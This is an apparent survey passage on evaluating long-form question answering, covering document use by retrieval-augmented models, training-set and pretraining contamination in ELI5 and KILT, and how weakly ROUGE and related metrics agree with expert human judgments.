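Fan and colleagues also grouped questions by how many of the reference answer's words appeared in the support document. Scores were higher when the overlap was high, but low overlap reduced their abstractive model's score much less than the extractive model's. They attributed this to the abstractive model compensating for poor documents. The later control suggests that the model may instead have taken little from the document even when it was good.

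The first systems tested on KILT also show a drop on ELI5. Petroni and colleagues report that BART scored 20.6 without any documents and 17.4 with documents retrieved by DPR. On Natural Questions, a set of Google search queries with short answers, adding DPR raised exact match from 21.8 to 41.3. Krishna and colleagues cite the ELI5 drop as a sign that other systems had the same problem as theirs. That conclusion seems hasty, because a model that ignored its documents should score about the same with and without them. A loss of three points suggests that the documents changed the answers, perhaps by making them shorter or less like Reddit prose.

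The evidence that models ignored their documents is strong for the 2021 system, where the overlap counts and the volunteers' votes agree with the ROUGE-L result. It is weaker for the other systems, which nobody in these papers tested with random documents. ROUGE-L alone could not show whether any of these systems used their documents, because if the score stays the same when the documents change, the model may have ignored them or may have used them in ways that don't increase its overlap with one Redditor's wording.

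### Why KILT ROUGE-L does not repair this

KILT ROUGE-L takes retrieval into account, since an answer keeps its score only if the system ranks an annotated page first. But the calculation never compares the answer with the page, so the score doesn't show whether the system used the page to write the answer.

If a system's answers do not depend on what it retrieves, they will score about as well when retrieval succeeds as when it fails. Its average KILT ROUGE-L will then be close to its R-precision multiplied by its average ROUGE-L. The ELI5 leaderboard scores are close to this product.

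| System | R-precision | ROUGE-L | Product | KILT ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2021 system | 10.7% | 23.2 | 2.48 | 2.4 |
| BART + DPR | 10.7% | 17.4 | 1.86 | 1.9 |
| RAG | 11.0% | 14.1 | 1.55 | 1.7 |

This shows that the combined score contains almost no information beyond the two separate grades. It doesn't prove that BART + DPR and RAG ignored their documents, since a system can use documents without gaining overlap.

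It also means that a submission can score well even if its retriever and its writer never interact. The best ELI5 retriever that Petroni and colleagues tested was a version of DPR trained on all of KILT's datasets at once, with an R-precision of 15.5%. Someone could submit its page rankings alongside answers that BART generated without any retrieved text. By the same multiplication, this entry would score about 3.2, above the 2.4 that put the 2021 system in first place. Even the question copied five times, which scored 16.9 on the test set, would reach about 2.6 with those rankings.

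Petroni and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for an answer can come from a different system, and that this is difficult to detect. *GripRank* (2023), a later paper on ranking passages, still describes KILT systems as expected to find the right evidence and ground their answers in it, but the KILT scores it reports measure only the first of these requirements.

Krishna and colleagues point out that the flaw may matter less for short answers. The annotated page for a trivia question often contains the exact answer, so a correct answer paired with the right page is at least supported by that page, even if the model could have produced it without retrieval. But a paragraph that shares a quarter of its words with a Reddit post may not be supported by the page it is paired with, even if that page is the right one.

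They also object to the rule as unfair, because it gives zero to a model that answers well from memory and because it considers only the top-ranked page, although their own system reads seven passages at once. Counting more pages would easily fix the second problem. Whether the first is a problem depends on the purpose of the benchmark, since a reader who wants to check an answer needs a source even if the model didn't need one.

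### Why the 2021 system ignored its documents

Krishna and colleagues say the model makes little use of the retrieved passages partly because some held-out questions repeat training questions, so it can answer them from memory. They suspect another cause is that the reference answers have so little in common with the retrieved passages.

The second explanation is that such a model is trained to predict each word of the reference answer from everything before it, including the passages, so it learns to use the passages only as far as they make those words easier to predict. On ELI5, the passages barely help. Human answers share 28.8% of their nouns, names and numbers with the retrieved passages (again leaving out words from the question), less than the 31.7% for answers the model wrote without seeing those passages. During training, retrieval improved perplexity only from 18.1 to 17.8.

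The passages may still have been useful, but the training objective rewards matching the exact words of the reference, so it does little to teach the model to use a passage that explains the point in other words.

The generator's design may have contributed. The Routing Transformer's attention is limited, so Krishna and colleagues placed the highest-ranked passages closest to the answer. A model that can attend to its whole input might have used the passages more. Their control can't separate these causes, because the one system they tested had all of them.

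### Large language models given the same test

LFQA has since moved from small models trained on ELI5 to large language models that read retrieved documents, as *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes. *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the random-document control on such models and got a different result.

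Chen and colleagues took 271 ELI5 questions and gave each model three or four snippets of about 100 words. The best snippets came from WebGPT, an OpenAI model trained to search the web and write answers from what it finds. In a check of 20 questions, WebGPT's snippets contained enough information to answer 85% of them. In the random condition, the models received snippets that WebGPT had found for a different question. A separate model then judged how many sentences in each answer were supported by the snippets WebGPT had found for the question being answered.

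| Model | No documents | Random documents | WebGPT's documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 34.0% | 33.5% | 73.5% |
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 32.1% | 27.8% | 59.8% |

This is similar to the word count by Krishna and colleagues, but it measures support instead of shared words. The 2021 system's overlap rose by 1.1 points when it saw the relevant passages, while support for GPT-3.5's answers more than doubled. Human annotators found an even larger difference on 100 of the questions. They judged that the documents fully supported 85% of GPT-3.5's sentences when it had read them and 22% when it had not. For Alpaca, the figures were 61% and 23%.

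Irrelevant documents also affected the models' answers differently from relevant ones. Answers written with random documents were the most similar to answers written with none, and the random documents supported only about 5% of GPT-3.5's sentences. They still changed the answers in other ways, for example by shortening GPT-3.5's from 219 words to 183. The effect on GPT-4 was much larger. Its answers were 480 words long without documents, 325 with WebGPT's documents and only 37 with random ones, because it often declined to answer when given random documents.

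Chen and colleagues attribute the contrast with the 2021 result to the earlier system's training, because the retrieved documents rarely contained relevant information and many test questions resembled those used in training. Their own models had no such training on ELI5, although the paper notes that ELI5 was one of the seed tasks behind Alpaca's training data. Their prompts also told the models to use information from the documents, which the 2021 system was never instructed to do.

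WebGPT provides some evidence for the first part of this explanation. It was also trained on ELI5 questions, but annotators found that its documents fully supported 95% of its sentences, so training on those questions is not enough to make a model ignore its documents. A likely difference is the answers it learned from. Unlike the Redditors who wrote the ELI5 references, the people who demonstrated the task for WebGPT gathered documents and wrote from them. Those documents supported 76% of their sentences, according to the automatic judge.

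The claim that LFQA models ignore their documents therefore doesn't hold for these larger models. Using documents is not the same as benefiting from them, though, and agreement with the reference can still fall when a model reads more. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, measured how many of the claims in an ELI5 reference answer also appeared in ChatGPT's answer. The share was 18.6% when ChatGPT answered from memory and 12.0% when it read five retrieved passages. Meanwhile, the share of its statements that its citations supported rose from 15.5% to 51.1%. (For the answers from memory, a program added the citations afterwards.)

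Gao and colleagues conclude from reading the outputs that irrelevant passages easily distract the models. This may partly explain the lower score, but the passages also contained few of the reference's claims, no larger a share than ChatGPT's answers did. A model that keeps to its passages will therefore miss most of what the Redditor said. Unlike ROUGE-L, this score compares claims rather than words, yet it still fell while support from the documents more than tripled.

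More recent work confirms that documents affect what models write, although much of it concerns other tasks. *DeFine* (2025) compared long articles written with and without retrieval, and those with retrieval scored higher on every criterion of its rubric. It did not test random documents, so its results don't separate the effect of relevant information from that of a longer prompt.

When the answer to a question is a single fact, researchers can test more clearly whether the model used a document by giving it one that contradicts that fact. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) does this with questions such as "What is the capital of France?" If the document names the wrong city and the model repeats it, the answer must have come from the document. This test is harder to set up for a question like the one about jellyfish, where a good answer doesn't depend on any one fact.

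Some models now rely on documents too much. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports this problem in its own model when every question in the synthetic long-context training data had to be answered from supplied documents. The paper describes it as a risk for search applications, where many retrieved documents are irrelevant. To measure it, the developers paired factual questions with documents that didn't contain the answer and checked whether the model's accuracy fell. In 2021, an unchanged score with irrelevant documents was a sign that the system was not using the documents, but in this test it is the desired result, because the model is supposed to disregard documents that don't help.

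## How training questions reappear in the held-out set

A system can ignore its documents and still answer well if it learned an answer to the same question in training. To keep models from doing well by memorizing related examples, Fan and colleagues computed the TF-IDF similarity of every pair of questions in their ELI5 dataset, about 37 billion pairs. They then drew the validation and test questions only from those without a close match.

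### Why a word filter misses paraphrases

In its usual form, TF-IDF turns a text into a list of weights, one for each word in the vocabulary. A word's weight is the number of times it occurs in the text multiplied by log(N/d), where N is the number of texts in the collection and d is the number that contain the word. The similarity of texts a and b is then

sim(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the weights of word i in the two texts, and ‖a‖ and ‖b‖ are the lengths of the two lists as vectors. A word adds to the sum only if it occurs in both texts. Two questions that ask the same thing in different words can therefore have a similarity near 0, for the same reason that the sound answer about white boats had a ROUGE-L of 0.

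The validation question about shielding electronics reads "Can you protect electronics from EMPs/solar flares? If so, how?" (An EMP, or electromagnetic pulse, is a burst of energy that can damage circuits.) Krishna and colleagues found a training question that begins by asking how an EMP ruins electronics and ends "Can It be protected against? How?" A full answer to it would also answer most of the validation question. But the two share only the words "electronics", "can" and "how", because exact matching treats "EMPs" and "EMP" as different words, and likewise "protect" and "protected". Another training question, "What are solar flares and why does it impact our electronics?", asks something else but shares "solar", "flares" and "electronics", so TF-IDF would probably rate it as the closer match. Reducing words to their stems would help here, but not if one question said "shield" and the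 other "protect".

The length of ELI5 questions makes this worse, because two people asking the same question rarely add the same paragraph of background. If the comparison covers the full text, every unshared word increases ‖a‖ or ‖b‖ and lowers the similarity.

Fan and colleagues checked whether their models scored higher on validation questions that resembled training questions, and found very little effect. This is weak reassurance, because they measured resemblance with TF-IDF, which they had already used to exclude the closest neighbours. A question that repeats a training question in new words could have been in any of their similarity groups.

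### The audit of the validation questions

Krishna and colleagues audited KILT's version of ELI5, which has 272,634 training questions and 1,507 validation questions. The ELI5 paper gives 237,000 training questions, so this may not be the exact split the filter produced. To find repeats, they used their own retriever, which compares vectors instead of words, and fetched the seven most similar training questions for each of 300 validation questions.

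Three crowdworkers then rated each pair. They gave it 2 if the questions were approximately the same, 1 if they were different questions on similar topics, and 0 if neither applied. The researchers used the majority rating and checked the ratings by hand.

For 81% of the validation questions, at least one of the seven paired training questions was a paraphrase, and every validation question had at least one on a similar topic. Of all the pairs of validation and training questions, 39.5% were paraphrases, 47.8% were on similar topics and 12.7% were neither. Validation questions with any paraphrases had about 3.4 on average, so people on the forum evidently ask the same questions repeatedly.

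Krishna and colleagues describe 81% as a minimum because a search limited to seven questions can miss paraphrases. But rating errors could have inflated the figure. The crowdworkers' agreement was only fair (Fleiss' kappa of 0.29), and a validation question counts as repeated if any of its seven pairs gets the top rating, so one mistaken rating is enough. If 5% of unrelated pairs wrongly got that rating, a question with no paraphrases would have a 1 − 0.95⁷ = 30% chance of counting as repeated.

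The manual check should have removed many such mistakes. Some of the disagreement is unavoidable, because it isn't obvious whether a five-part question about EMPs is "approximately the same" as a question about one of the parts. Most validation questions seem to have a near-equivalent in the training set, but the exact share depends on how similar two questions must be to count as equivalent.

An automatic check gave a much lower figure. Krishna and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model, to recognise paraphrases using pairs of questions from the website Quora. It flagged at least one paraphrase for 43.6% of all validation questions, and for 46% of the 300 that people had rated. The researchers noticed that it often rejected valid paraphrases whose words or sentence structure differed a lot, so even a trained classifier partly shared the weakness of TF-IDF.

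They also point out that only 37% of the Quora training pairs are paraphrases, which could make the classifier less likely to flag one. This can't explain much, since the share among the ELI5 pairs was almost the same, 39.5%. The crowdworkers may have defined paraphrases more loosely than the people who labelled the Quora pairs.

Mahapatra, Blagojevic and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison in *New Methods & Metrics for LFQA tasks*, using the Hugging Face copy of ELI5 and Sentence-BERT, a model that represents sentences as vectors. They confirmed a substantial overlap, but less than the 81%. They had only distributions of similarity scores and no human ratings, so the number of questions that count as repeats depends on the similarity threshold chosen. They also describe a new version of ELI5 without most of the paraphrases above a certain similarity. Its overlap was much lower on the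 same measure, but paraphrases that Sentence-BERT fails to recognise could remain.

### What copied answers score

If most validation questions have a paraphrase in training, a system could copy the answer instead of writing one. Krishna and colleagues tested this with the training questions their retriever found. In one test, they copied the longest answer available. In another, they copied the answer with the highest ROUGE-L against the validation references, which no real system could identify.

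| Copied answer | ROUGE-L, validation | ROUGE-L, test |
|---|---|---|
| Longest, closest training question | 20.7 | 18.7 |
| Longest, seven closest training questions | 21.1 | 18.5 |
| Highest-scoring, closest training question | 22.4 | – |
| Highest-scoring, seven closest training questions | 28.5 | – |

The longest answer to any of the seven questions scored higher than both RAG and BART + DPR, and about the same as the longest human answer to the validation question itself, which scored 21.2. Copying an answer from a similar question scored five points higher than copying a random training answer. Some of that gain may come from length, since the random answers weren't chosen for being long.

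The score of 28.5 is higher than that of any real system in the comparison, but most of its lead comes from using the references to choose which answer to copy. Searching seven questions instead of one raised the score by 6.1 points when the answer was chosen using the references, and by 0.4 points when it was chosen by length. For the question about shielding electronics, the best copied answer scored 27.4 and the human answer scored 18.6.

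Fan and colleagues had also tried copying training answers, but their baseline scored much lower, at 12.5. It averaged the vectors of the words in each question, found the closest training question and returned its answer. They concluded that memorizing training answers is not enough for the task.

That conclusion may be right, but the score is poor evidence for it. Fan and colleagues compared each copy with a single reference, while KILT takes the best match among several. Averaged word vectors are also a cruder way to find paraphrases, and nobody selected the copies for length.

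### Did the repeats raise the scores?

Krishna and colleagues divided the validation questions into those with and without a paraphrase among the seven training questions, once by the classifier's labels and once by the human ratings. The table gives the 2021 system's scores for each group. One might expect much better scores on questions that had appeared in training. Recall@5 is how often the retriever's top five pages included an annotated page.

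| Labels | Paraphrase in training? | R-precision | Recall@5 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier (1,507 questions) | Yes | 17.0 | 25.8 | 24.6 |
| Classifier (1,507 questions) | No | 10.4 | 17.7 | 24.2 |
| Human (300 questions) | Yes | 14.0 | 20.0 | 24.3 |
| Human (300 questions) | No | 5.3 | 17.9 | 24.8 |

Retrieval was better on the repeated questions. By the classifier's labels, R-precision was 6.6 points higher, a gap that would very rarely arise by chance in groups this large. The retriever had learned to place each training question near its answer, so a paraphrase would land near the right content too. Wikipedia may also cover the topics people often ask about better than other topics.

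ROUGE-L hardly differed. It was 0.4 points higher for the repeated questions by the classifier's labels, and 0.5 points lower by the human ratings. The second result doesn't mean that repeats hurt. Only 53 of the human-rated questions had no paraphrase, and half a point in so small a group could easily be noise. (The R-precision of 5.3% for the same group amounts to about three questions.)

The first comparison has a different problem because the classifier missed many paraphrases. It flagged 46% of the human-rated questions, while people flagged 81%. Even if all its flags were right, about two-thirds of the questions it didn't flag also had a paraphrase. Its "No" group therefore consists largely of repeats in less similar wording, so the comparison would understate any real advantage of repeated questions over new ones.

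These results don't support the claim that repeated questions inflated ELI5's ROUGE-L scores. If the classifier's labels were perfect, dropping every repeated question would lower the system's score from 24.4 to 24.2, much less than its lead of about six points over BART + DPR. Mahapatra and colleagues call any LFQA model trained on ELI5 "suspect" because of the overlap. That is reasonable if one wants to know whether a model can answer new questions.

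The repeats may still have affected the answers. A system that had learned the right explanation from one Redditor would gain little ROUGE-L when scored against another's wording, and Krishna and colleagues warn that the small difference in scores may be misleading for this reason. A better test would be to have people judge the answers separately for the two groups of questions.

The repeated questions may still explain why the system did not need its documents. Krishna and colleagues had first trained it on books from before 1919 and were surprised by how much it knew. It can't have learned from those books how to protect modern electronics from solar flares with a Faraday cage, so it most likely learned this from ELI5 answers. It is less clear whether it needed answers to a paraphrase of the same question or only answers on the same topic. Running the random-document control on only the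 unrepeated questions would help, because documents should matter more there if the system was relying on paraphrases.

### How short-answer datasets compare

The effect of repeated questions is much easier to see when answers are short. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) examined TriviaQA, WebQuestions and the short-answer version of Natural Questions. The datasets' creators had split them at random, with no exact duplicates between the parts.

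Lewis and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each test set and gathered up to 50 training questions with a similar answer for each. Expert annotators then searched these for paraphrases of the test question that had the same answer. They found one for 33.6% of the test questions in TriviaQA, 32.5% in Natural Questions and 27.5% in WebQuestions. Two annotators labelled 100 examples, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.85, far higher than the 0.29 on ELI5. A shared answer such as "Bob Geldof" makes it much easier to decide whether two questions are the same.

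ELI5's 81% is not directly comparable with these figures, because its raters did not require the answers to match. The repeats also seem to be of different kinds. In the short-answer datasets, 81 of 100 sampled pairs differed by only a word or two. For example, two questions ask who played Pink in the film of *The Wall*, and only one mentions Pink Floyd. A TF-IDF filter would catch most pairs like this, so the repeats left in ELI5 are more likely to be ones it misses.

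Lewis and colleagues then compared exact match on three groups of test questions. The table gives the results for Natural Questions. FiD reads 100 retrieved documents at once. The last row shows the results for a program that finds the most similar training question and returns its answer.

| System | All questions | Question repeated | Only the answer repeated | Neither repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
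| BART, no documents | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| DPR | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| RAG | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| FiD | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| Copied training answer | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

BART could answer almost no questions that it hadn't seen in training. About a third of the test questions repeat training questions, and these account for roughly four-fifths of BART's correct answers. Simply copying answers from the training set did slightly better overall than BART. Systems that could consult documents did better on new questions, but their scores still fell by half or more. Some of this drop may be because the new questions are harder, since Lewis and colleagues expect them to have fewer common answers, such as countries and public figures.

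On ELI5 the same comparison gave a difference of only 0.4 points, probably mainly because of the metric. A model that memorizes "Bob Geldof" from a training question has the exact string that counts as correct, so exact match rises steeply. A memorized paragraph about EMPs is just one of many possible answers, so ROUGE-L barely changes. A small effect on ROUGE-L is therefore much weaker evidence that a test set doesn't repeat training questions than a small effect on exact match would be.

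### Test questions in pretraining data

ELI5 and KILT controlled which questions went into the training set, but developers first train large language models on more web text than they can check by hand. Although KILT keeps its ELI5 test answers hidden, they come from public Reddit threads, which a web crawl can collect. A large language model may therefore have been trained on the reference answer itself, whereas the ELI5 training set contains at most answers to similar questions. If the model reproduced the reference from memory, its ROUGE-L would be close to 100.

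*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) reviews how common such contamination is. When the developers of GPT-3 checked its training data in 2020, they flagged over 90% of the examples in some benchmarks. An audit of Llama 2 found significant contamination in over 16% of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions.

The usual safeguard is again a count of shared words. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) traces it to GPT-3 and describes a current version that finds sequences of 8 to 13 words occurring in both a test set and the training text, and removes the matches. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) uses a strict form of the filter, which discards a document for a single shared sequence of 13 words, but acknowledges that this does not rule out paraphrased leakage. The filter also doesn't catch every exact copy, because the question about shielding electronics has fewer than 13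 words and could never match by itself.

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, showed that rewording or translating test items was enough to evade string matching. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on such variants scored about as high as GPT-4 on the test. They also built a detector that uses a language model to compare meanings, and found that 8% to 18% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, overlapped with public training collections such as RedPajama.

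*SoftMatcha 2* (2026) also finds that exact matching misses contamination. It presents a search tool that accepts words of similar meaning, and lists 36 test items that only this tool flagged. Manual checks confirmed semantic contamination in items on subjects such as electric circuits and burnout.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that training models on items equivalent in meaning to part of a benchmark could also raise their accuracy on the rest of that benchmark, but mostly not on related benchmarks. In ELI5, every audited question had a training question on a similar topic, so removing only the paraphrases might leave a model with an advantage that wouldn't carry over to other questions.

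By contrast, *MultiSynt/MT* reports that removing the flagged documents had no measurable effect on test results in a controlled training comparison. But its filter flags only shared wording, so paraphrases could have remained in both versions of the data. All of this work also concerns tests with checkable answers, such as code and multiple choice. For long answers scored by ROUGE-L, the effect could again be hard to detect.

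### Keeping test questions new

Krishna and colleagues suggest two ways to build a cleaner held-out set for ELI5. One is to search for paraphrases automatically and have people confirm them before removal. The other is to reserve whole subjects for testing, for example by keeping every question about sports out of the training set. They recommend splitting the full pool of questions again because pruning the existing held-out sets would remove most of their questions. With 81% overlap, fewer than 300 of the 1,507 validation questions would remain.

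A new split can't remove what a model read in pretraining, so some later LFQA test sets use questions posted after the model's training data ends or taken from examinations held offline. A recent date ensures that the model hasn't read that thread, but forum users repeat each other so often that the forum will have answered many of this year's questions before. The date also stops protecting the test set once developers train the next model on more recent text.

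Offline examinations partly avoid the first problem, since their questions and model answers were not originally on the web. They still cover standard topics, so a language model will have been trained on textbook explanations of the same material, although that is closer to how a student prepares. Publishing the examinations as a benchmark puts them online, and *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* points out that new benchmarks soon turn up in code repositories, discussion forums and other datasets.

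## How well overlap scores agree with human judgments

In 2021, readers preferred human answers to a system's answers, even though the system's answers had scored higher on ROUGE-L. A metric can be wrong about one system and still be right most of the time, so researchers need many answers that people have judged to find out how often ROUGE agrees with them. Researchers measure this agreement in several ways, and the same metric can look excellent on one measure and nearly useless on another.

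### Agreement over pairs, answers and systems

Pairwise accuracy is the simplest measure of agreement. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and pairwise accuracy is how often the metric scores that answer higher. If the person can't call a tie, flipping a coin would give 50%.

Correlation over answers uses ratings instead of choices. A person rates each answer, and the researcher checks whether answers with higher ratings also get higher scores from the metric. The answers usually respond to different questions, so the correlation falls if the metric gives answers to some questions higher scores for reasons unrelated to quality, such as the length of the reference.

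Correlation over systems compares each system's average human rating with its average overlap score. Lin used this measure when he tested ROUGE on summaries, and it is the kind of agreement that matters for a leaderboard.

Averaging over many questions makes it much easier for a score to agree with human judgments about which system is better. Suppose system A's answer is better than system B's on every question. A's ROUGE-L is 1 point higher on average, but the gap varies between questions with a standard deviation of 7 points. If the gaps follow a bell curve, ROUGE-L scores A's answer higher on only about 56% of the questions. Over 1,000 questions, however, the standard deviation of the average gap is 7/√1000 = 0.22 points. The true gap is more than four times that, so ROUGE-L almost always ranks A first.

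Averaging removes only the errors that cancel out. If B's style also adds 3 points to its score on every question, A's 1-point lead becomes a 2-point deficit, and ROUGE-L almost always ranks B first. A larger test set makes this wrong ranking more likely. The 2021 system probably had this kind of advantage, because it wrote long answers and imitated Reddit prose.

A high correlation between overlap scores and human judgments across systems is little evidence that the two agree on single answers. The correlation also may not hold for systems that differ more in style or length than the ones compared.

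### Judgments from experts

*A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023) was the first targeted study of how to evaluate LFQA. Earlier human judgments had come from volunteers and crowdworkers, who often didn't know the subject. Xu and colleagues hired 13 experts in biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, computing and history. Each had at least a bachelor's degree in the field and had passed a paid trial.

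The experts compared 140 pairs of answers. In 75 pairs, one answer came from a version of GPT-3 and the other was a popular Reddit answer. In the other 65, both came from Reddit, and one had more up-votes. The questions dated from the second half of 2021, after the model's training data ended. For each pair, an expert picked the better answer and wrote a paragraph explaining the choice, which took 15 to 30 minutes. Two or three experts judged some pairs, so there were 260 judgments in total, which cost $845.

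The experts preferred the model's answer to the popular Reddit answer 61.8% of the time, averaged over the seven fields. The figure was 90% in economics and law but only 24% in history, where the human answers were longest. In the 2019 and 2021 studies, readers had preferred the Reddit answers by a wide margin. This change is a problem for any score that compares answers with a reference, because if a model often writes better answers than popular Redditors do, making its answers more like the Reddit ones could make them worse.

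The experts agreed with each other on about 80% of pairs, and the crowdworkers who compared answers for WebGPT agreed 73% of the time. A perfect metric could agree with a human slightly more often than humans agree with each other. Suppose each expert independently picks the truly better answer with probability p. Two experts then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.80 when p is about 0.89. A metric that always picked the better answer would therefore match a single expert about 89% of the time. This assumes that one answer is truly better, which isn't obvious for long answers.

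### How often ROUGE picked the same answer

Xu and colleagues combined their experts' choices with those from WebGPT and the 2021 study, for a total of 3,478 comparisons of overall quality. The table shows the pairwise accuracy of ROUGE-L, two newer metrics (BERTScore and BLEURT), and a rule that always picks the longer answer.

| Answers compared | Pairs | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | BLEURT | Longer answer |
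|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert pairs | 129 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| WebGPT and human | 637 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Two WebGPT answers | 1,923 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| 2021 system and human | 419 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Two versions of the 2021 system | 370 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

Weighted by the number of pairs, ROUGE-L agrees with human judgments about 52% of the time. Its best result, 58%, covers only 109 of the expert pairs, because the history questions had no spare answer to use as a reference. Random guessing would do at least that well on those pairs about 6% of the time.

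The 0.43 result is harder to attribute to chance. People preferred the human answer in 81% of those pairs, so ROUGE-L probably scored the system's answer higher in most of them. This is consistent with the system's higher average ROUGE-L score.

ROUGE-L did no better on narrower judgments than on overall quality, so the breadth of overall quality doesn't seem to explain its poor agreement with people. Its accuracy was between 0.46 and 0.54 on which answer was more coherent, and between 0.40 and 0.51 on which was more factual.

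Picking the longer answer beat ROUGE-L in three of the five groups. On the expert pairs, it did as well as two models that Xu and colleagues had trained on WebGPT's comparisons, which scored 0.67 and 0.69. The experts may have preferred complete answers, which tend to be longer. But length isn't a reliable metric either, since it scored only 0.48 on the two versions of the 2021 system.

### What the experts valued, and why they disagreed

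To find out what people look for in an answer, Xu and colleagues read 50 explanations by their experts and 50 by WebGPT's crowdworkers. The experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 of their explanations and the crowdworkers in 20. One expert marked down an answer about blood clots because it contained the false claim that blood thinners break up clots. Crowdworkers generally couldn't catch such an error on their own. They checked statements against the supplied documents, which covered only part of the answer.

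Experts based their choice on completeness 12 times, and crowdworkers did so 6 times. When asked why people go bald on top but not at the sides, a Reddit user offered a single theory about scalp tension, while the model gave both a hormonal and an environmental cause. The expert preferred the model's answer because it covered more, but noted that both answers left out genetics. Both groups most often based their choice on how easy the answer was to follow. Crowdworkers relied more than experts on conciseness and specific detail, which a reader can judge without knowing the field.

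Some of this difference may come from the forms the two groups filled in. The experts were asked to comment on errors, missing parts, irrelevant material and clarity. WebGPT's crowdworkers could skip the explanation, and those who wrote one used about a quarter as many words as the experts. The two groups also judged different questions. But people with a degree in biology probably find more errors in an answer about biology, and the gap on factual accuracy is large.

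The experts still disagreed on about one pair in five. Xu and colleagues attribute this to experts weighing the same qualities differently, not to some of them judging badly. For example, two competent readers can disagree about whether a complete but dense answer is better than a clear but partial one. Agreement beyond chance (Fleiss' kappa) ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Chemistry, law and computing had one expert each, so agreement in those fields is unknown.

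Xu and colleagues conclude that a single overall score is not meaningful, and recommend judging factual accuracy, completeness and clarity separately. That may go too far, since the experts' overall preferences agreed 80% of the time. Their disagreements also don't explain ROUGE-L's poor performance, because the metric missed most of what they agreed on.

### Comparing meanings instead of words

BERTScore and BLEURT address the most obvious weakness of ROUGE, which treats "pale" and "white" as unrelated. To compute BERTScore, a language model turns every word of the answer and the reference into a vector that depends on the surrounding words. Write a₁ to aₙ for the answer's vectors and r₁ to rₘ for the reference's, all scaled to length 1, so that the product of two vectors measures their similarity. Then:

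- precision: P = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ aᵢ·rⱼ
- recall: R = (1/m) Σⱼ maxᵢ aᵢ·rⱼ
- BERTScore: F = 2PR/(P + R)

Each word is matched to the most similar word in the other text, and a near-synonym gets partial credit. BLEURT is a language model trained on human ratings to predict how well one text conveys the meaning of another.

In the boat example, both metrics would give some credit to the sound answer, that pale colours absorb less heat, which scored 0 on ROUGE-L. But they would probably also give the false answer a high score. A language model tends to give "absorbs" and "reflects" similar vectors because they occur in similar sentences, and nearly all the other words match the reference. These metrics also don't help an answer that gives a different but equally valid explanation, because they still compare it with the reference.

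In the comparisons that Xu and colleagues collected, neither BERTScore nor BLEURT was consistently better than ROUGE-L. BERTScore matched human preferences in 61% of pairs when both answers came from versions of the 2021 system, but in only 46% when one answer was written by a person. In those mixed pairs, BERTScore matched human judgments of which answer was more factual 39% of the time, and BLEURT 33%. BERTScore and ROUGE-L scored the same answer higher in only 63% of pairs, but in most groups they were about equally inaccurate.

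### A larger benchmark with checked references

The expert pairs were few, and their references were just other answers Redditors had posted. Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) built a larger benchmark, *LFQA-E*, to fix both problems. It has 1,618 questions and 7,323 comparisons, 6,130 in English and 1,193 in Chinese, though the paper's conclusion gives slightly higher totals. The English questions are recent ones from the ELI5 forum, with the top-ranked answer as the reference. The Chinese questions and their reference answers, written by teachers and professors, come from exam papers. Annotators with a relevant background discarded any reference that didn't cover the question.

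For each comparison, two annotators listed the reference's key points, checked which ones each answer contained, and chose the better answer or called a tie. This procedure should suit a metric like ROUGE because the annotators, like Lin's judges, checked how much of the reference's content an answer covered.

The comparisons were deliberately difficult. The human answers in each pair had similar votes or exam marks, and the model answers came from two models of similar strength, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4o also rewrote the human answers to clean them up, which would have removed some of the Reddit phrasing that raises ROUGE scores.

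For a human baseline, the researchers had three more people, all with doctorates, judge the pairs. The table compares them with some of the automatic judges. The English and Chinese columns show how often each judge gave the same verdict as the annotators, including ties. The last column averages the two languages, excluding pairs the annotators called a tie.

| Judge | English | Chinese | Without ties |
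|---|---|---|---|
| Three people with doctorates | 83.3% | 76.5% | – |
| Longer answer | 42.8% | 52.6% | 49.8% |
| ROUGE-1 | 55.5% | 49.7% | 55.7% |
| BERTScore | 54.1% | 52.4% | 56.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama | 54.4% | 53.6% | 57.6% |
| GPT-4o | 61.7% | 53.2% | 63.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 63.5% | 56.7% | 64.8% |
| o1-mini | 62.9% | 58.9% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 64.8% | 60.1% | – |

When ties are included, chance accuracy is no longer exactly 50%. ROUGE almost never gives two long answers the same score, so it gets nearly every tie wrong. Leaving out the ties raises its accuracy in English from 55.5% to 57.5%, which implies that only about 4% of the English pairs are ties. The same calculation gives about 8% for Chinese.

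On the English pairs without ties, ROUGE is therefore right 57.5% of the time, almost exactly its 0.58 on the earlier expert pairs. With about 6,000 pairs this is very unlikely to be luck, so ROUGE does pick up something about quality. It just isn't enough to choose between two answers. (This is ROUGE-1, which ignores word order, but ROUGE-L would probably do about the same on long texts.)

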